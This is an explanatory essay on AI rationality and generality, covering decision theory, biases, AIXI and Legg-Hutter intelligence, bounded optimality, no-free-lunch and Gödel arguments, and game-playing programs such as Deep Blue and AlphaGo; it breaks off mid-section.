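# Could AI become more rational than humans, and how would narrow AI become general?

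## Rational behaviour, narrow ability and general intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that take thought in people, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. For most of its history, the field produced systems that could each do only one of these things. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do many of them. This raises two linked questions. The first is whether AI systems can form beliefs, make choices and act more rationally than people across many fields, not only in a game or a laboratory task. The second is how a system that is good at one task could become good at most tasks, and then better at them than any human. The answers depend on what "rational" and "general" mean, and specialists use both words in several senses.

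### Belief and choice

*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives the definitions that most psychologists use. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Instrumental rationality means taking the action that suits one's goals, given those beliefs. A person can have either without the other. A smoker who wants a long life and knows the mortality figures has good beliefs but makes a poor choice. A traveller who takes every sensible precaution against a danger that does not exist has bad beliefs but chooses well given them. These definitions can apply to a program without implying that it has an inner life, since its "belief" can be the probability it outputs for a claim and its "choice" the option it outputs.

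The usual standard for beliefs is probability theory, and its central tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, often called the base rate. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Stanovich and West illustrate the rule with a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most often answer 95%. The rule gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test flags one real case and about 50 healthy people.

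For choices, the standard is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* writes the value of a prospect P as

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where the x's are the possible outcomes, the p's their probabilities, and u (for "utility") a number for how much the chooser values each outcome. Suppose that every euro counts the same to you. A coin toss that loses you €10 or wins you €20 is then worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. With a two-thirds chance of losing, the same bet is worth nothing.

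In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for why a rational person should add things up in this way rather than, for example, simply avoid the worst outcome. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, whether or not they ever do the calculation. The chooser must be able to compare any two prospects, and if they prefer P to Q and Q to R, they must also prefer P to R. No prospect may be infinitely better than another. Finally, a preference between two prospects must not reverse when the same third prospect is mixed into both in the same proportion. People often break this last condition, as the economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed in experiments with pairs of lotteries. The result is useful for studying machines because a tester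 can check the conditions from a system's choices alone, without understanding what goes on inside it.

### Paying to go round in a circle

To explain what is so bad about breaking the conditions, *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) starts from a story about an academic hired in 1955. The hire holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at 5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at 6,000. The hire prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank makes up for slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A, because the gap in pay is large. The dean offers to replace A with C for 20 dollars, and the hire pays. The dean then replaces C with B for another 20, and B with A for 20 more. The hire wanted every swap and nobody lied, but the hire now has the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can begin again.

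An obvious defence is to look ahead. A hire who knows the whole sequence can see that accepting B leads to paying to get A back, and so to ending up with A minus the fee. The hire prefers C to that, and so stops at C. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats this trap, but builds another that it doesn't. The hire again holds A. The dean first offers to close the matter for a small fee, with the hire keeping A. If the hire refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the hire refuses again, to swap A for C. The hire would accept C at the last offer, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and the hire would take B. The first offer is therefore really a choice between B and A minus the fee, and the hire pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

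Philosophers still argue about how much this proves. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, notes that the long-standing objections show how someone can keep circular preferences without being exploited, and argues that parallel objections defeat a newer version of the trap that was meant to undercut them. It seems safest to treat the lost money as a symptom of inconsistency rather than the fault itself. Inconsistency is also hard to test for in practice, because the conditions apply to preferences held at a single moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and someone who chooses differently later may just have changed their mind. A tester who puts the three comparisons to a language model in three separate conversations has much the same problem.

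### Humans as a disputed yardstick

In the 1960s many psychologists thought of people as decent intuitive statisticians. Kahneman and Tversky spent the following decade undermining that view. In one of their problems, a cab hits someone at night and drives off in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and in tests under similar conditions the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky gave versions of the problem to several hundred people, who typically answered that the cab was Blue with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 0.41. Respondents gave the witness's reliability as their answer and ignored how rare Blue cabs are. Kahneman and Tversky found many such patterns and called them biases because the errors lean in a predictable direction.

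Some critics of these findings say the experimenters misidentified the correct answer, because the cab problem has no single solution without a theory of how witnesses testify. Others accept the results but doubt that they generalise. In one problem, most people judge a combination of two descriptions to be more probable than one of the two alone, which is impossible. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 which was more *frequent* instead of more *probable*, the share making the error fell from 77% to 27%. The neglect of base rates disappeared when Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reran another classic problem and let people draw the cases blindly from an urn, so that they could see the sampling was random.

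A deeper objection is that the classical standard of rationality can demand impossible or wasteful computation. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for deciding as well as limited time, information and computation allow. He pointed out that playing chess by exact calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Real decision-makers instead "satisfice", Simon's term for setting a threshold for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the classical theory, noticed a similar problem. To obey the theory strictly, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Machines can extend these limits but, like people, cannot escape them.

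Gigerenzer went further than Simon and argued that a shortcut can beat a more elaborate method. His best-known example, Take-the-Best, is a rule for questions such as which of two cities is larger. A person using it checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable (for instance, whether a city has a team in the top football league), and answers on the first clue that separates the two cities, ignoring the rest. On many data sets, this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, especially when there were few examples to learn from. This shows that ignoring information isn't always a mistake. However, someone has to rank the clues by reliability beforehand, which is a good part of the work, and later comparisons found that ordinary machine-learning methods did just as well.

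Much of this disagreement is about which standard to judge people by. Kahneman and Tversky compared people's answers with the laws of probability, while Gigerenzer looked at their results in a particular environment. In a 2013 experiment, Andreas Jarvstad and colleagues had people point a finger at targets, reason about stated odds and do mental arithmetic. People did well on all the tasks by a lenient standard and badly by a strict one. The team concluded that differences in scoring explained most of the gap psychologists had long seen between near-optimal pointing and poor reasoning about odds. So a machine that gets the cab problem right has beaten most people at applying probability theory to a written puzzle, but this doesn't show whether it would judge better than they do in everyday life.

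### Three things "more rational" can mean

Stanovich and West's research on people suggests that a sufficiently intelligent system will not necessarily be rational. In their studies of university students, scores on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlated with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35, so differences in intelligence account for roughly 4% to 12% of the differences in reasoning. The tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side was almost unrelated to intelligence. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard also failed a simple puzzle: a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is five pence, but ten comes to mind first. Correlations tend to be smaller in a select group such as university students, though Stanovich and West report that correcting for this still leaves plenty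 of room for intelligent people to be irrational. A more serious reservation is that they measure rationality largely with tasks from Kahneman and Tversky's tradition, so anyone who sides with Gigerenzer about those tasks will trust the results less. Still, a high score on a hard exam is weak evidence of good judgement in a person, and there is no reason to assume it is better evidence in a machine.

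The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven meanings of "rationality". For comparing machines with people, three of them matter most, and each goes with its own kind of test:

- **More consistent.** The system's probabilities add up, its preferences don't run in circles, and rewording a question doesn't change its answer. Psychologists' choice experiments mostly test this.
- **More accurate.** The system's beliefs match the facts more closely. Forecasting contests test this, since the world eventually supplies the answers.
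- **More successful.** The system reaches its goals more often, or at lower cost, in a given environment. Games test this, and so does running a business.

Doing well on one of consistency, accuracy and success does not guarantee doing well on the others. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of none every day is perfectly consistent but nearly always wrong. An investor with accurate forecasts can go bankrupt by betting too much on each. Accuracy alone can also mislead. If fewer than 3% of card payments are fraudulent, a program that labels every payment legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but useless, because it catches no fraud. Success depends on luck and resources as well as judgement, so a fair comparison has to give humans and AI the same information and resources. None of the three standards measures whether a goal is worth having, so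 someone could be perfectly rational in pursuing a goal as pointless as counting the blades of grass on a lawn.

### Breadth and level

*Narrow AI* performs one task or a small family of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that such systems excel in their own domain but do not transfer what they have learned to other domains. *General intelligence* is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Some researchers have turned this idea into formal measures. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, here means a system at roughly the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks.

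Breadth and level of performance are different things, though they are often confused. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. A ten-year-old can do a far wider range of things than any chess program, but loses at chess to all the good ones. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems by both breadth and performance. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The same scale applies to narrow systems. The version of the classification in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess program Stockfish and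 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman narrow systems.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns used by Morris's team, which treat generality as something a system either has or lacks. They propose five degrees of it instead. Their objection is reasonable, because a program that plays every board game is broader than one that plays only chess, yet it still can't book a flight. A system's performance is also only as general as the set of tasks chosen to measure it, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), and whoever claims to have reached AGI usually chooses those tasks.

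*Superintelligence*, or ASI, is the corner of the table that combines a high level of ability with great breadth. A common definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher bar by comparing the system with large organisations of humans instead of individuals. AlphaFold is too narrow to meet either definition, however well it predicts protein structures.

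### From a general problem solver to specialists, and back

AI researchers aimed for generality early on. By 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, but everything in it was specific to logic. In 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver, which kept the machinery for solving problems separate from the description of any particular task. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) explains its main method, means-ends analysis, with a trip from an office in Pittsburgh to one in Menlo Park, California. The program compares the present situation with the goal and finds the most important difference, here a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then looks for an action that reduces such a difference, and finds a flight. The traveller isn't at the airport and has no ticket, so the program makes each of these a new, smaller problem and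 works on it the same way.

The method worked on a variety of puzzles, but a programmer first had to tell the system which actions existed and which facts about the situation mattered (the traveller's location and money, for example, but not the colour of their coat). Working that out is often the hard part of a problem. The program also tended to go deeper and deeper into one subproblem without taking the whole problem into account.

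Meanwhile, researchers who wanted useful results were finding that specialised knowledge worked better. Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, a program that works out a molecule's structure from the pattern of fragments it leaves in a laboratory instrument. They designed it to handle any molecule within a very large domain, but the number of possible structures was a problem. The atoms of leucine, a common amino acid, can be put together in about 10,000 ways. *On Generality and Problem Solving*, by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, estimates that rules specific to one family of compounds made the program up to 30,000 times faster on that family than its most general methods did. DENDRAL matched the best human experts on a few families but was a novice or worse in most of chemistry. The researchers suspected a kind of natural law, by which a problem solver gains power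 as it gives up breadth, and Newell himself wrote much the same in 1969. During the 1970s, "expert systems" full of hand-written knowledge about one field became a leading branch of AI.

Language models get their breadth from training rather than from knowledge that people write in by hand. Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on an enormous quantity of text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns whatever helps with prediction, including grammar, a good deal of chemistry and law, and the common mistakes that appear in the text. Developers then train the model further on examples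 of instructions with good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and each attempt receives a reward based on a human rating or an automatic check, such as whether a program ran or a sum was right. Training then makes the kinds of output that earned more reward more likely. Most systems in use also have a scaffold, a surrounding program that supplies the model with prompts, tools such as web search, a memory, and often several tries at the same problem.

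## AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a rational agent

The most exact definition of a perfectly rational agent comes from reinforcement learning, which is also the last stage in training most language models. In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that acts, observes what happens next and receives a reward, a number for how well things are going. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, worked out what the best possible agent would do if it began with no knowledge of its surroundings. Nobody can build this agent, which he later called AIXI. But its definition does not depend on human ability, so it is a natural starting point for asking whether anything in principle stops a machine from being more rational than a person.

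### How AIXI chooses

Bayes' rule updates an agent's existing probabilities, and expected utility uses the probabilities of outcomes to rank actions, but neither supplies the initial probabilities. Hutter took these from Ray Solomonoff's general method for predicting the next item in a sequence, developed in the 1960s, and combined them with planning.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers every such rule that a computer could run. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. With heavily biased coins,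 it is better to guess none or two, and a good agent would notice the bias after enough tosses and switch. Chess is also an environment in this sense, and so is a conversation or a job, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the rest of the world.

Many environments will fit whatever the agent has seen so far. To choose among them, AIXI applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. By Occam's razor, 10 is the better answer because it comes from a simpler rule.

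To put a number on "complicated", Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since there is no shorter way to produce it than to list the tosses. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. AIXI's prediction is then a weighted mixture of the predictions of all the environments:

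$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e \mid a)$$

Here a is a series of actions, e is a series of observations and rewards, and ν(e | a) is the probability of e in environment ν if the agent takes actions a. The Greek letter on the left is xi, hence the name AIXI.

A small example shows the whole procedure. Suppose the agent faces a box with a left and a right button, only one of which pays out on any turn, and has just three hypotheses. In A, left always pays (K = 1, weight 0.5). In B, right always pays (K = 2, weight 0.25). In C, the paying button alternates, starting with right (K = 3, weight 0.125). On the first turn, the total weight is 0.5 for left and 0.375 for right, so the agent presses left. If nothing comes out, A is ruled out. B now has probability two-thirds and predicts right, while C has probability one-third and predicts left, so the agent presses right. If that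 fails too, only C remains, and every later press pays.

AIXI does the same with infinitely many hypotheses, and it compares whole sequences of future actions instead of single presses. It will therefore give up some reward now if what it learns is likely to bring more later, and it stops exploring when that is no longer likely. Genewein and colleagues point out that this settles the old reinforcement learning problem of how much an agent should explore, without a special bonus for curiosity.

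Hutter proved that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all the environments, weighted by simplicity. But other agents can do better in particular environments. A chess program would easily beat AIXI in their first game, because AIXI would have to discover the rules. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare an inexperienced AIXI with a trained language model. Genewein and colleagues suggest giving AIXI the model's training data first.

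### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. Their score for an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is the set of all computable environments, μ is one of them, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. They scale rewards so that the total in any environment never exceeds 1.

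If only three environments counted, with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, a specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the third and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125. A generalist that earned 0.5 in each would score 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.4375, three and a half times as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, a complicated environment with a tiny weight, so it would score below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

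AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only because Legg and Hutter designed the score around it. They do not know where humans would rank, but they suspect that a human might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the eyes, ears and skin. Nobody can check this directly, since the score involves K, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011) offered a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but conceded that building a test from the definition isn't straightforward. The AI researcher François Chollet prefers a different measure, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

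### The best program for a real machine

K, the length of the shortest program for an output, is uncomputable because finding that program means trying shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. Hutter proposed a computable version that does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per decision. Its running time grows as t × 2^l. For 1,000-bit programs, equivalent to about 125 characters of text, 2^l has 302 digits.

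Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfect rationality is the wrong target. The world changes while an agent is choosing an action, so outside trivial environments no physical agent can always do what is best at that instant. Requiring only that the agent eventually find the right answer is too weak, since a chess program that meets this standard may take 10^50 times too long to choose a move. It is also hard for an agent to work out the ideal amount of thinking for each decision, because that is another decision, and often a harder one.

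Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of actions. Fix a machine M and an environment E, and consider the set L of all programs that M can run. The *bounded-optimal* program is the one that performs best:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Because they allow only finitely many programs for each machine, there is always a best one. They showed how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as the example. Bounded optimality is related to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality but is stricter, because a bounded-optimal agent must do as well as its hardware permits, while a satisficer stops at an answer that is good enough.

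Bounded optimality also simplifies the comparison with humans. If a larger computer can run every program a smaller one can, just as fast, its best program must be at least as good as the smaller one's. This reasoning still applies to hardware more powerful than a human brain. However, the definition guarantees only that a best program exists, and training may never find it.

Genewein and colleagues see a possible route from today's methods to the ideal. A network trained to predict a huge variety of text is, in effect, learning to compress it, which makes the network a rough but practical approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Developers could then add planning, as AIXI's design suggests. The researchers consider these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still have trouble learning continually and planning robustly.

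### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but it is itself uncomputable, so it cannot include itself among the things it reasons about. It could learn that bricks break windows, but it cannot properly represent the possibility of a brick landing on the computer that makes its decisions. It also cannot model a second AIXI, which is a weakness in a theory of rational behaviour because agents often have to deal with others who are also reasoning. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed both problems in 2025 with an extended theory, in which agents are part of the environment and can reason about others like themselves.

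A more damaging objection concerns the weights. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the *reference machine* that runs it. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant. The change also adds only a limited number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictions. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such guarantee.

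The three-environment example shows why. In a language where the third environment has the one-bit program, that environment weighs 0.5 and the other two weigh 0.25 and 0.125. The specialist's score rises to 0.5 while the generalist's stays at 0.4375, so the specialist now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter's central construction is the dogmatic prior. They pick an arbitrary policy and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight. As a result, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never discovers that deviating would go unpunished, because everything it sees while following the policy fits the punishing environment and the harmless one equally well. If the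 task is to predict a string of zeros and ones, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time. Some reference machines even give an agent that does nothing a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described its theory as free of parameters and AIXI as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The 2015 proof, which Hutter co-wrote, shows that the reference machine is in fact a parameter. A defender can reply that the machines that cause trouble are contrived, and could require one that is easy to translate to and from some standard machine. But somebody still has to choose the standard, and Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from mathematics and failed. Forcing the agent to explore more helps in the long run, but it also makes the agent try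 actions that it has every reason to think disastrous. With any reference machine, AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the results of the actions it actually takes.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues mention another objection, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to care about when people live in just one. Both criticisms seem fair. Together with Leike and Hutter's proof, they make the score a poor measure of how far a given machine is above or below a given person, but they do not limit machines to the human level.

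### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* of the 1990s appear to rule out good general learners. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning method is equally accurate on examples it has not seen. For yes-or-no questions, that average accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

The proof relies on giving every possible problem equal weight. Suppose you have watched the weather for ten days and want to predict the eleventh. If all sequences of wet and dry days are equally likely, half of those that match your ten days have rain on the eleventh, whatever pattern you think you have spotted. In such a world, neither people nor machines could use experience to make better predictions.

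Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are very different from randomly chosen strings. At most about one in 500 strings of a given length can be produced by a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself, whereas real data sets compress a great deal. Different kinds of data also seem to share the same sort of simplicity. The team took tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well, even though the data were not visual. Language models also gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, even before training.

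The theorems imply that no learner is best in every conceivable world, and that every successful learner has a built-in preference for some patterns over others. AIXI, for example, gives more weight to simpler patterns. The theorems do not imply that a machine needs a separate method for each task, or that evolution gave humans the best preferences for our world.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

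In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that some true statements are unprovable in any consistent system of axioms and rules that a program could list and that covers basic arithmetic. A consistent system is one that never proves a contradiction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989 onwards, argued that this separates minds from machines. A machine that proves theorems is equivalent to such a system, F. Gödel's method produces a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine can never prove it. Lucas and Penrose concluded that the mathematician is not a machine.

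The weak point is the assumption that F is consistent. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for a program complex enough to do everything a mathematician can. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so it is far from clear that they are as consistent as the argument requires. A machine also doesn't have to rely only on what it can prove. It can accept axioms as probably consistent because they have led to no known contradictions, which is largely why people accept them.

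Penrose does not think the mind is supernatural. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be a kind of computation that ordinary computers cannot do. That requires new physics, which Penrose has suggested looking for in the way quantum states collapse. Nobody has yet found a physical process that computes what a computer cannot. Even if one were found in the brain, machines might still forecast or run a business better than people do, since these tasks don't depend on recognising Gödel sentences.

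### Could learning from people be intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that the mind may be a computation and argue that it is still not feasible to build one by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that behaves roughly like a human. The standard is low: the program only has to pick humanly possible behaviour somewhat more often than random choice would.

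Their proof links this task to a known problem. Given examples with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either a short program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, the problem is to decide which is true. It is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method that always works, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If Ingenia's method always succeeded, it could solve this problem by running on the examples and checking whether the program it finds beats chance, so Ingenia's task must be just as hard. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that existing ones are at best "decoys".

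In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the argument. The examples in the known hard problem can come from almost any source, including one that scrambles its labels with cryptography. Ingenia's come from human beings, whose behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour but fail on scrambled labels, so it wouldn't solve the hard problem. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij's team proved only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. He checks this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof still works, which would mean that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, but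 neural networks learned to do so years ago. The same proof would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite, and that people may never find the right built-in preferences for training a general system. In the 2026 paper he adds that evolution, a physical process, has already produced human minds. If producing them were intractable, Earth's history would be an exponentially unlikely fluke, unless all those hard problems have fast solutions. This argument works well against the broad claim that nobody can create human-like minds, but less well against the narrower claim about Ingenia, because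 evolution did not work by copying examples of human behaviour.

The most recent argument of this kind is in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which holds that human minds and societies are too complex and changeable for anyone to model. Its key term is *non-ergodic*, which describes a process whose average over many cases differs from what happens to one case over time. For example, a bet might multiply your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round, and almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a system trained on past human behaviour is not guaranteed to cope with future behaviour. They reject the reply that a computer could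 simulate a brain, because nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for some 10^26 interacting particles.

They are right that there is no guarantee. But people have no guarantee either when they act in a changing world on the basis of limited experience. To be more rational than a person, a machine only has to cope better under those conditions. It doesn't need a model of the brain's particles, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without simulating one. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI's environments include non-ergodic ones, so non-ergodicity is no obstacle in principle.

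Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about the evidence for machine ability are better founded. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, although some of the flawed problems lowered scores by rejecting correct answers.

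### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that would apply to a superintelligence of any design. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so a mind spread across the planet could not react as a single unit any faster than that. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation for a given mass, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of space can hold with a given amount of energy. Today's computers are far from these limits, and shortages of chips, power or data could slow progress much sooner.

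Other limits come from the physical world. An agent must wait five years for the results of a five-year drug trial unless someone can simulate human bodies precisely enough to replace the trial. Measurements have finite precision, and in a system like the weather, small errors grow until even a very intelligent forecaster's predictions are useless. Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically unattainable.

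Mathematics also sets limits. Gödel's theorem applies to any machine that works from fixed axioms, and no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. Many planning problems are NP-hard, but this describes the worst case, and delivery companies find good routes every day without proving that they are the shortest. Partly because the usual case can be easier than the worst case, Genewein and colleagues think the list of limits is of little help in predicting particular achievements, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

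## Programs that beat everyone at games

Board games remove most of the difficulties that AIXI faces. The player knows the rules, sees the whole position and can tell who won, and a program can play millions of practice games. The main remaining difficulty is the amount of calculation, which Herbert Simon pointed out in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates the number of possible games as b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. Chess has about 35 moves per position and lasts about 80 turns, which gives roughly 10^123 games. Go has about 250 moves per position and lasts about 150 turns, which gives about 10^360. A strong program therefore has to estimate how good a position is without playing it out, and look ahead selectively. If a win counts as 1, a draw as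 0 and a loss as −1, the ideal estimate is the position's expected utility.

### Deep Blue's hand-made judgement

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. It considered its own moves, the replies to each, its answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that both sides would choose their best option. Alpha-beta search saves much of this work because once one reply refutes a move, the program can skip the other replies. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that 480 special-purpose chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes the machine could check every line about 12 moves deep, counting both players' moves, and it followed forcing sequences further.

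Deep Blue could calculate far more than Kasparov, but it scored positions using chess knowledge that people had written by hand. Its chips detected more than 8,000 features of a position, such as an exposed king or a trapped piece, and the engineers tuned how much each one counted. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation, often adding features to correct mistakes from particular games. An earlier machine in the series could not detect bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The engineers fixed this with a software patch, which slowed the whole machine down.

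### AlphaGo learns where to look

No scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead. Its *policy network* gives a probability to each legal move. The team first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely. The trained copy beat the original in over 80% of games.

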